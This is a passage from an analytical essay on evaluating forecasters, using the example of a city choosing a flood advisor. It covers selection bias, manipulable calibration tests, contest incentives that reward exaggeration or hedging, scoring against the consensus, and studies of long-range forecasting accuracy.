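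The tests are less useful for choosing among strong candidates. Merkle and colleagues found that the tests generally gave more information about weak forecasters than about good ones. On the full one-hour test, the top 20% of participants were about as accurate at forecasting as superforecasters, but only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. A city that considered only the top quarter would turn away a third of the superforecasters who applied.

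The 75% would also shrink among people of similar ability. If the city's shortlisted experts varied half as much as the study's participants in the skill the test measures, and other sources of variation stayed the same, the test would explain only 43% of the differences in their accuracy.

### How honest forecasters can have misleading records

Advisors can build impressive records without saying anything false, most simply by publicising only their correct calls. Suppose an ordinary advisor makes 20 calls and gets 11 right. Someone who hears about only those 11 would calculate a likelihood ratio of 14 in favour of skill, whereas the full record favours ordinary ability by a factor of 2.7. Vague wording makes this easier, because the advisor can count doubtful cases as successes.

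A firm can get the same result by starting many records and keeping the best. If it employs 20 ordinary advisors and each makes three independent calls, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets all three right. The firm can then advertise that advisor's perfect record. The problem also affects AI forecasters, because developers can test many versions at once. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, with the market price. None clearly beat the price after a correction for making 527 comparisons at once. Without that correction, about 26 would have appeared to differ from the price at the 5% level even if all 527 had been exactly as good as it.

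Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. A careless forecaster who reports 90% for events that are really 95% likely will have an average Brier score of 0.05. An expert who correctly reports 60% for events that are 60% likely will average 0.24, which looks much worse. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves a general version of this. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect a worse average after answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly. Any report between 40% and 60% will make the average worse whatever the outcome.

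A forecaster can also get a better score by waiting. Suppose two people both believe that the yearly risk of the storm tide is 10.2%. One forecasts in 2026 that there is an 80% chance of it happening by the end of 2041. The other waits until the start of 2041, when no such tide has come, and forecasts a 10% chance. If none comes that year either, the first has a Brier score of 0.64 and the second has 0.01, even though they agreed about the yearly risk.

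Platforms that reward people for making many forecasts create a different problem, because forecasters can do well by copying the crowd. Suppose two forecasters report 20% and 80%, and a third reports the average, 50%. The third will have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while the other two will average 0.34. Someone who knows nothing can therefore appear better than the average participant. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that one of its two writers, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that copying the median could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. A forecaster could also make bad forecasts from extra accounts to make the average easier to beat.

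### Making records comparable

The city can prevent much of this by choosing the questions itself. It could give every candidate the same 100 questions about tides, rainfall and river levels over the next year, using gauges far enough apart that one storm would not settle a dozen questions at once. Each forecast would need a date and precise wording, and an independent body could keep the forecasts so that nobody could quietly drop the failures. The city should also ask how many forecasters or AI models each firm tried before choosing the one it presented.

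Comparing forecasters who answered different questions can be very misleading. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the newer AI models on one leaderboard had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters they seemed to be catching up with. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound.

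Scores also need to be corrected for timing. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a score that compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of the consensus forecast on the same question at the same moment. Copying the consensus earns a zero, and forecasting late gives no automatic advantage because the consensus reflects the same late information.

Forecasters can still distort their average by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose the consensus gives an event a 5% chance, and a forecaster who knows that it won't happen reports 0%. This forecast is perfect, but it improves on the consensus by only 0.0025. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that good forecasters typically beat the consensus by 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster would protect their average by skipping the question. The city could add up the improvements instead of averaging them, or count each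 skipped question as an improvement of zero in the average.

Forecasters who gain from beating others have a reason to keep their evidence to themselves. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster reported commenting less over time after realising that "it's better for me not to share." If there is a prize for first place, forecasters may also do better by exaggerating their forecasts.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

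Even with unlimited data and no selective reporting, someone who knows nothing can pass some tests of forecasting skill. The best-known example is a test of calibration, which could be applied to many years of daily rain forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 proof that a person can pass by choosing forecasts partly at random, whatever the weather.

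Randomness is essential to this result. An opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster makes a random choice after the opponent has settled the day's weather. A short proof by the game theorist Sergiu Hart works as follows:

1. Imagine a game over a long but fixed number of days. The opponent chooses the weather, possibly at random, and the forecaster wins by passing the test.
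2. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, reporting the true probabilities would almost always pass, because a good test rarely rejects someone who knows the truth.
3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every method the opponent could use. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single random way of forecasting does almost as well against all of those methods.
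4. The forecaster can work out this strategy from the rules of the test, without knowing anything about the weather.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration to a wide class of tests that use the observed outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. This is because the second step of the argument requires only that a test rarely reject an informed forecaster. Making such a test stricter helps only if the test also starts to reject people who know the truth.

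This weakness also matters for payment. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that rewards an expert for offering a theory but imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. The penalty should deter people who know nothing, but they will accept the contract anyway if they can almost certainly pass the test.

An expert who does know the truth can also mislead a principal who checks only calibration. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that the expert can pass this check by replacing different honest forecasts with their average. Suppose the expert advises many cities, and the true risk is 20% in half of them and 40% in the rest. Reporting 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. But if every city faces the same costs as the city in the earlier example, a buyout is worthwhile above one third, so the averaged forecast would persuade all of them to build walls,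 including those at 40%.

One of several ways around the theorems is to ask for a complete theory at the start, including what the expert would forecast after every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of complete theories that an informed expert passes with certainty and that no random strategy can pass on every sequence. But if the city can list a finite number of ways the world might work, an ignorant expert can still find a strategy that is very likely to pass under all of them.

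The city could instead assume that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, show that under this assumption there is a useful test that an ignorant expert can no longer be sure of passing. The assumption could suit repeated draws from a stable process, but it is a poor one for storm tides when the sea is rising, because floods become more likely in later years.

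Comparing two experts is often more practical than testing one alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a tester can identify which of two experts is informed by comparing the probabilities each gave to what happened, much as a total log score does. An uninformed expert is unlikely to do as well unless their forecasts are close to the informed expert's. If neither expert is informed, the tester may only learn which one is less mistaken.

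Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed another method, which checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. A tester would collect the cases in which one expert said 80% and the other said 20%, and see how often the event happened. They showed, according to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), that an expert who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one can pass only under a mathematically small set of possible processes. The proof assumes an unlimited series of forecasts, but the city has only one case in which its advisor said 80% and the others said 20%.

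## Why rewarding correct bold calls favours overconfident advisors

Anyone who predicts rare events often enough will eventually get one right. A principal with few settled forecasts to go on may still look for one striking success, such as predicting the last great flood when hardly anyone else did. Such a success can seem like good evidence of skill because few people predict a rare event by luck.

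Imagine 1,000 advisors, of whom 900 are careful and 100 are bold. A rare flood happens, and 27 of the careful advisors (3%) and 30 of the bold ones (30%) had predicted it. The bold advisors are 10% of the group but 53% of those who predicted the flood.

Waiting for a second success makes the problem worse. If the same percentages apply to the next rare flood, about one of the 27 careful advisors and nine of the 30 bold ones will predict it. More than 90% of the advisors with two correct calls will then be bold.

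### The evidence that bold callers forecast badly

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management, made this argument in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of economists. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the work from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, the model shows that forecasters who overreact to a single signal predict extreme outcomes more often than those who use all the available information, who seldom predict them because they are so rare.

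A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Two forecasters predict the highest tide of each year. Each has a reading of the coming tide, but the reading's error is typically as large as the tide's variation from year to year. The careful forecaster allows for this error by predicting a height halfway between the long-run average and the reading, while the overreacting forecaster predicts the reading itself. The results below count a tide as extreme if it is at least two standard deviations above average, and assume that both the tides and the errors follow a bell curve.

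| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tides correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Predictions of an extreme tide that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error (tide's variance = 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The overreacting forecaster predicts ten times as many of the extreme tides, but has twice the average squared error. The middle row also matters to the city, because an extreme prediction from a forecaster who rarely makes them deserves to be taken seriously.

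Denrell (2013) summarised laboratory evidence in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Harvard Business Review. People whose wild bets paid off became known for those successes but were on average the worst predictors. Personality seemed to explain why they made such bets.

The survey data came from the Wall Street Journal, which asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation. According to Freakonomics, a podcast that interviewed Fang, the study covered seven consecutive surveys. An economist made a correct extreme call when both the forecast and the outcome were more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist who made the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others.

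Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last survey and was one of the few to foresee high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A post on the investing blog Daily Speculations criticises the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. This is a real weakness, because all the economists were forecasting the same economy and seven surveys contain few independent surprises. The post also reports a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme calls and average error, and objects that forecasters who make many extreme calls will naturally have larger errors. This objection is less damaging because it is close to Denrell and Fang's own argument. If people who stray from the consensus catch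 more surprises but also make larger errors, their correct extreme calls are a poor guide to their accuracy.

Denrell goes further in remarks published by Warwick Business School, saying that "successful bold predictions don't signal the competence of the predictor at all." This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose ten of the 900 careful advisors are replaced by ten with real insight, who predict 60% of the rare floods that occur. After one flood, six of the roughly 63 advisors who called it have real insight. A correct call therefore raises the chance that an advisor is insightful from 1% to about 10%, although bold advisors still outnumber insightful ones by five to one among those who called the flood.

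False alarms in years without floods distinguish the two groups. If bold advisors predict a flood in 30% of those years and insightful ones in only 1%, about 3% of the bold and 90% of the insightful will give no false alarms in ten such years. Among advisors with one correct call and no false alarms, the insightful outnumber the bold by about six to one. When an advisor has correctly predicted the last flood, the city should therefore ask to see every other flood warning that advisor has given.

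The selection argument also depends on careful forecasters being right to be cautious. When most people underestimate how fast something is changing, as they did with recent AI progress, bolder forecasters may also be more accurate.

### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

A public inquiry after a flood makes the same mistake if it examines only the forecasts for that flood. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) measured the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. A skilled forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always predicted the average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the skilled forecast.

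| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was almost four times the skilled forecaster's, but on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did best. Asking for probabilities instead of single numbers did not help, because the extremist also had the best log score on those outcomes. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but the highest tide of the next fifteen years is not highly predictable.

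Experts have good reason to expect this kind of scrutiny. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. An expert who followed the case might well decide that raising a false alarm is safer than missing a disaster.

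A principal can avoid the bias by grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. The city could collect every case in which its advisor gave an 80% chance of a flood and count how many floods followed. If it instead collected every flood and looked up what the advisor had said, it would favour alarmists. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

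### Why a prize for the best score encourages exaggeration

Advisors may exaggerate if only the best score wins a prize, even if the city counts every forecast and uses a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, and so would expect an 80% chance.

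A small prize is enough to make exaggeration worthwhile. Under the city's $100,000 Brier payment, an advisor who believes 80% but reports just over 90% loses about $1,000 in expected payment. If exaggerating raises the advisor's chance of winning the prize from 20% to 80%, any prize above about $1,700 makes up for that loss. In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest of this kind, in which two forecasters received a proper score plus a bonus for being best. They found that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

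Real competitors do behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

When many forecasters compete, each has a reason to predict something different from the others. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest in which the forecasters closest to the outcome share a prize. An honest forecast is the most likely to be exactly right, but a forecaster who wins with a prediction further from the common expectation shares the prize with fewer people.

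For example, suppose everyone expects the highest tide to be 3 metres, one advisor's private estimate is 4 metres, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3.5 metres. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, the advisor reports about 3.62 metres. A city that knew about this exaggeration could work out the private estimate from the report, but its correction would introduce an error if the advisor had been honest.

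Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which unusually high professional forecasts tended to turn out too high, as their contest model predicts. This doesn't prove that the forecasters were exaggerating on purpose, because people who sincerely overreact to their own evidence, like those in Denrell and Fang's model, would produce the same pattern.

### How an ignorant rival can beat an expert

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, worked out how an uninformed forecaster should compete against an expert. In the simplest case, both forecast a single event. The expert knows its true chance is 20%, while the uninformed forecaster knows only that the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 80%.

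The rival's best strategy is to toss a coin and report either 0% or 100%. The expert's best reply is to report 0%, even though the true chance is 20%. Half the time the rival also reports 0% and a random draw decides the tie, so the rival wins this way 25% of the time. The other half of the time the rival reports 100% and wins if the event happens, which adds 10 percentage points. The rival therefore wins 35% of the time, compared with 20% for honestly reporting 50%.

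An honest expert who reported 20% would do even worse against this rival, winning only half the time. The rival wins after reporting 0% if the event doesn't happen, or after reporting 100% if it does.

More competitors make it harder for the expert to win. Against ten ignorant rivals who each report 0% or 100% at random, an expert who reports 0% wins only about 15% of the time, so a city that hired the winner would usually hire someone who knew nothing.

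Adding questions helps the city identify the expert, but it doesn't make the expert report honestly. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a true chance of 20% or 80%, and the expert's rivals always report 50%. An expert who reports the true chances wins unless the less likely outcome occurs on four or more questions, so the chance of winning is 88%. If the expert moves halfway towards the rivals, reporting 35% instead of 20% and 65% instead of 80%, the expert loses only if the less likely outcome occurs on five or more questions, so the chance of winning rises to 97%.

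This is called hedging. Monroe and colleagues compare it to a sports team that plays cautiously to protect a lead, while the team that is behind takes risks. They prove that if one forecaster is far better than the rest, hedging halfway can beat near-honest reporting no matter how many questions the contest has. With 100 questions in the example above, the honest expert would win more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging would gain very little. But the expert still has no reason to be honest, and the city could suffer, because a report of 35% instead of 20% would put the risk just above one third, the level at which the buyout becomes worthwhile.

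Contests don't always go wrong in this way. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about what the other will report and neither expects to finish far ahead.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to draw the winner by lot and give better forecasters a higher chance. With n forecasters, a suitable formula is

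chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

Here each score is 1 minus the Brier score, and the forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Forecasters can change only their own score, so they maximize their chance of winning by reporting what they believe. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would not work, because that sum depends on the outcome, and forecasters would gain by shifting their reports towards the less likely outcome.

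In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% would expect to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%. Honesty is now the slightly better strategy, and the draw gives the two forecasters almost equal chances.

With many questions, the organisers can hold a separate draw for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, though sometimes slowly. If two forecasters have average Brier scores of 0.14 and 0.20, roughly the gap between the best superforecasters and the rest of the crowd, the better one would win about 53% of the draws. That forecaster would have about a 73% chance of winning the prize after 100 questions and 97% after 1,000.

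The version with separate draws guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the outcomes of the questions are independent. Questions about sea levels at neighbouring harbours would fail this condition. The city might also struggle to explain to residents why it chose its flood advisor partly by lottery.

### Why advisors also hide their disagreements

Advisors who worry about their reputation may instead stay too close to the consensus. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that pension fund managers often want to be "completely within the pack", because nobody can blame them much for a mistake that everyone made.

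*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains how a wish to look well informed, and not only fear of blame, can make forecasters too cautious. The advisor whose private model predicts a 4-metre tide when everyone expects 3 metres would honestly forecast 3.5. If the city assumes the forecast is honest, it can work out that the model predicted 4. But the advisor expects the tide to be about 3.5 metres, so the model will probably look half a metre too high.

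The advisor would look better if the city believed the private model had predicted 3.5 metres. Reporting 3.25 metres creates that belief, because the city will assume that 3.25 is the midpoint between 3 and 3.5. An advisor who wants to seem well informed therefore moves the forecast towards what everyone already thinks.

A city that understands this will stop taking the figures at face value. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the advisor can credibly convey only whether the private evidence points above or below the common expectation, not how far. That would be a serious loss for the city, because a city that knows only that the risk is above 20% can't tell whether it is above one third.

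Concern for reputation and the desire to win push forecasters in opposite directions, and Marinovic and colleagues find that the two pressures cancel out only when they are exactly balanced. A principal therefore can't fix exaggeration simply by punishing advisors who disagree with the majority. If the advisor who believes 80% reports 30% to avoid punishment, the city will build the wall even if it trusts that figure completely. Some scores that compare forecasters with each other before the outcome is known can discourage dissent in the same way.

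### Contrarians who will not change their minds

A contrarian should still change a forecast when the evidence goes against it. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2010) tested whether stock analysts do this. Their data covered more than 6,200 analysts and about 3,500 companies from 1990 to 2008, according to Financial Planning's *Stock Analysts Dig in Heels When They're Wrong*.

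In an example from IR Impact's *When sell-side analysts refuse to admit they're wrong* (2011), analysts on average expect a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter and $4.00 this year, but it earns only $0.90 this quarter. An analyst who predicted $1.10 missed by more than one who predicted $1.00, but will probably cut the full-year forecast by less.

Beshears and Milkman found that revising in this way made forecasts less accurate on average, though it could have been reasonable if the contrarian analysts had better private information about the rest of the year. They also found no evidence that analysts gained financially by standing firm, and Financial Planning reports that stubborn analysts were punished. Beshears suggested that the analysts had put time and effort into their view and wanted to be vindicated.

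The city can watch for the same behaviour. If its advisor spreads the 80% evenly over the fifteen years and no storm tide has come by the end of 2031, the advisor's own figures imply a 73% chance for the remaining ten years. An advisor who still says 80% then, without new evidence, has ignored the five quiet years. Lowering the forecast only to 73% isn't stubborn, because five quiet years are weak evidence against the original forecast.

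### Scoring every forecast against the consensus

A fair rule should reward an advisor for being right when others are wrong, without rewarding disagreement itself. The city can do this by subtracting the log score of the consensus forecast from the advisor's own. If the advisor reports q and the consensus is c, the result is

ln(q/c) if the tide comes, ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)) if it does not

An advisor who repeats the consensus always gets zero. If the consensus is 20%, an advisor who reports 80% gains 1.39 if the tide comes and loses 1.39 if it doesn't. The rule is still proper, like the earlier Brier payment measured against the consensus.

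This rule penalises exaggeration heavily. Raising the report from 80% to 99% adds only 0.21 to the score if the tide comes, but subtracts 3.0 if it doesn't. An advisor who believes the chance is 80% would expect to score 0.83 by reporting 80% and 0.40 by reporting 99%. If the true chance is 20%, an advisor who reports 80% would lose 0.83 on average.

The city can distinguish bold advisors from insightful ones by counting every forecast. Suppose the consensus forecast is 20% for each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. An alarmist reports 80% every time. A selective advisor reports 80% for 15 events, 12 of which happen, and 10% for the other 85, eight of which happen. An overconfident advisor picks the same 15 events but reports 99% for them.

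| Advisor | Correct bold calls | Failed bold calls | Total score against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 20 | 80 | −83.2 |
| Selective | 12 | 3 | +16.0 |
| Selective but overconfident | 12 | 3 | +9.6 |
| Repeats the consensus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alarmist would win a prize for the most correct bold calls despite having by far the worst total. Levitt says his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in fifteen years. If she had given each crash a 90% chance and the consensus had matched the actual frequency of 13%, she would have gained 3.8 points from her two successes and lost 28 from her 13 failures.

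The total score can also be used directly in Bayes' rule because, as Lerch and colleagues explain, the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If one of the two sets of probabilities is correct, comparing this ratio with a threshold is the most powerful way to test which one it is. A score of 1.39 corresponds to a ratio of 4. If the city initially sees a 10% chance that the advisor's probability is right and a 90% chance that the consensus is, a storm tide would raise the advisor's chance to 31%, while fifteen quiet years would lower it to about 3%.

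The city must record the consensus before the advisor's forecast becomes public. Otherwise, an advisor who persuades the other experts loses credit for being right first. If the consensus rose from 20% to 60% before the city recorded it, an 80% forecast would earn only 0.29 if the tide came. The city should also score skipped questions as zero, and limit forecasts to between 1% and 99% so that one mistake can't produce an infinite loss.

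Finally, the city should pay each advisor according to their total score rather than award a prize for the highest total. Such a prize would give advisors the same reasons to exaggerate or hedge as any other contest.

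## Whether accuracy over months predicts accuracy over decades

If the city tests its candidates on a year of tide and rainfall questions and hires the one with the best score, it is assuming that the winner's skill will also apply to the storm tide. That question is difficult partly because of its longer horizon, but it may also call for different knowledge, since the pace of sea-level rise matters a great deal over fifteen years and hardly affects next month's tides.

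Some invented figures show how much depends on this assumption. An advisor with real long-range skill would give the flood warning 80% of the time if the tide is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't. An advisor without that skill would give it 40% of the time in either case. If the city starts at 20%, its belief after the warning depends on how likely it thinks the advisor is to have long-range skill:

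| Chance that the advisor has long-range skill | Likelihood ratio of the warning | City's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.9 | 69% |

The buyout breaks even when the city's belief is one third, which requires about a 36% chance that the advisor has long-range skill. In the earlier example, 70 correct calls out of 100 made the city 93% sure of an advisor's short-range skill. If only people with short-range skill can have long-range skill, the buyout is worthwhile when the chance that the skill carries over is at least 39%.

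### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a small set of long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger study of political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

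In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and 40 more about whether countries would break up or borders would move. The 1988 group included four experts on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group included 11, as well as nine experts on borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists.

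The nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, but the difference was not statistically significant. The last column below shows the score for always forecasting the observed base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate every time |
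|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts' advantage came mainly from discrimination, the ability to distinguish countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't, on which they scored twice as high as the non-experts (0.046 against 0.023). Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. The experts' nuclear forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

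Forecasters' errors, measured by Brier score, grew by about 0.005 for each year added to the forecast horizon on border questions and by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons questions. These increases don't measure lost skill alone, because more events happen over longer periods. Someone who always forecast 0% would have scored 0.02 on the five-year nuclear questions and 0.12 on the 25-year ones. On border questions, they would have scored 0.10 at five years and 0.23 at 25 years.

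A measure of discrimination avoids this problem. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. In a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear experts did almost as well at 25 years (97%) as at five (98%), while the non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both experts and non-experts fell from about 86% to about 75%.

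A forecaster can also judge the next five years well and then extend the forecast badly. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years.

### How much three nuclear powers can show

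These results come from very little data. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country.

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with non-experts on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, and found a difference that luck would produce less than once in a thousand times. But that calculation treats the 126 results as independent, when only ten involve a country that went nuclear and all ten come from the same three countries.

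The 25-year forecasts also often tested accuracy over a much shorter period. A 1997 forecast that Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years came true the next year. Across both sets of forecasts, only one correct "yes" took more than ten years to arrive, when North Korea's 2006 test settled the question that 13 people had answered in 1988. The forecasts that countries would *not* go nuclear could be confirmed only after the full 25 years, but many of those were easy.

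The study therefore shows that, on one subject, some experts could separate likely from unlikely cases over decades. It can't show how common such skill is, and because it compares groups, it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best over five years also did best over 25.

Tetlock and colleagues consider a determined sceptic's objection that the questions were easy, the period was calm, and the experts' opinions happened to suit it. They reply that the experts still did better when the comparison included only the three countries that went nuclear. This check is weak because anyone who gave higher probabilities of a country going nuclear would do better on it. A better check adds countries that were under suspicion but never declared a weapon, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, and the experts still did better.

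Iran shows how much a score can depend on a single turn of events. On average, the experts gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and the non-experts gave it 46%, so an Iranian bomb would have slightly increased the experts' lead. In their follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues warn that this lead would "vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb had led other countries in the region to acquire nuclear weapons too. But in their original calculation, which rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all gone nuclear, the standardised gap between the groups fell only from 0.40 to 0.36.

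The 1997 experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when none occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Over 100 years the two groups almost agreed, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would not help a principal who wanted to estimate the chance of a nuclear war by 2097.

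### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

According to Tetlock and colleagues, Daniel Treisman, one of three political scientists who commented on the study, thinks predictability depends on how regular the underlying causes are. When causes are very regular, non-experts get the answer right too, and when they are very irregular, nobody does. Expertise helps in between. Building a bomb involves a fairly well-defined set of conditions, whereas borders move for many different local reasons. Treisman also argues that long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones, citing the effect of economic development on democracy.

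Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists relied too heavily on one theory, that states in a dangerous world will eventually want their own bomb. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. The generalists gave higher 25-year probabilities than the experts for Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%), Japan (10% against 5%) and Taiwan (7% against 1%). But the experts gave slightly higher probabilities for Germany and Iran, which are also risks under the theory.

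In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast (2023) argues that outsiders underestimate the technical difficulty of making a bomb, while border disputes demand less specialised knowledge. He also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to score, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, but he assumed in a footnote that NATO would dissolve. Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate", but it would be fairer to call it untested, because NATO expanded instead.

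Poast's point matters for the city because two advisors can reach the same figure for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. A second forecaster reverses the two figures. Both put the chance that the government survives and gets the bomb at 18%, so they would receive the same score. But once the government has survived, the first should expect a bomb and the second should not. A principal could not tell from a record of accurate overall forecasts which of them to follow next.

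### What a tournament on risks to humanity found

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to link short-range accuracy with views about the distant future. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

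The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

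Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of an advisor who predicts a surprise, because a high score on them may show little more than a habit of expecting no surprises.

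The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters did not tend to be more or less worried than the others.

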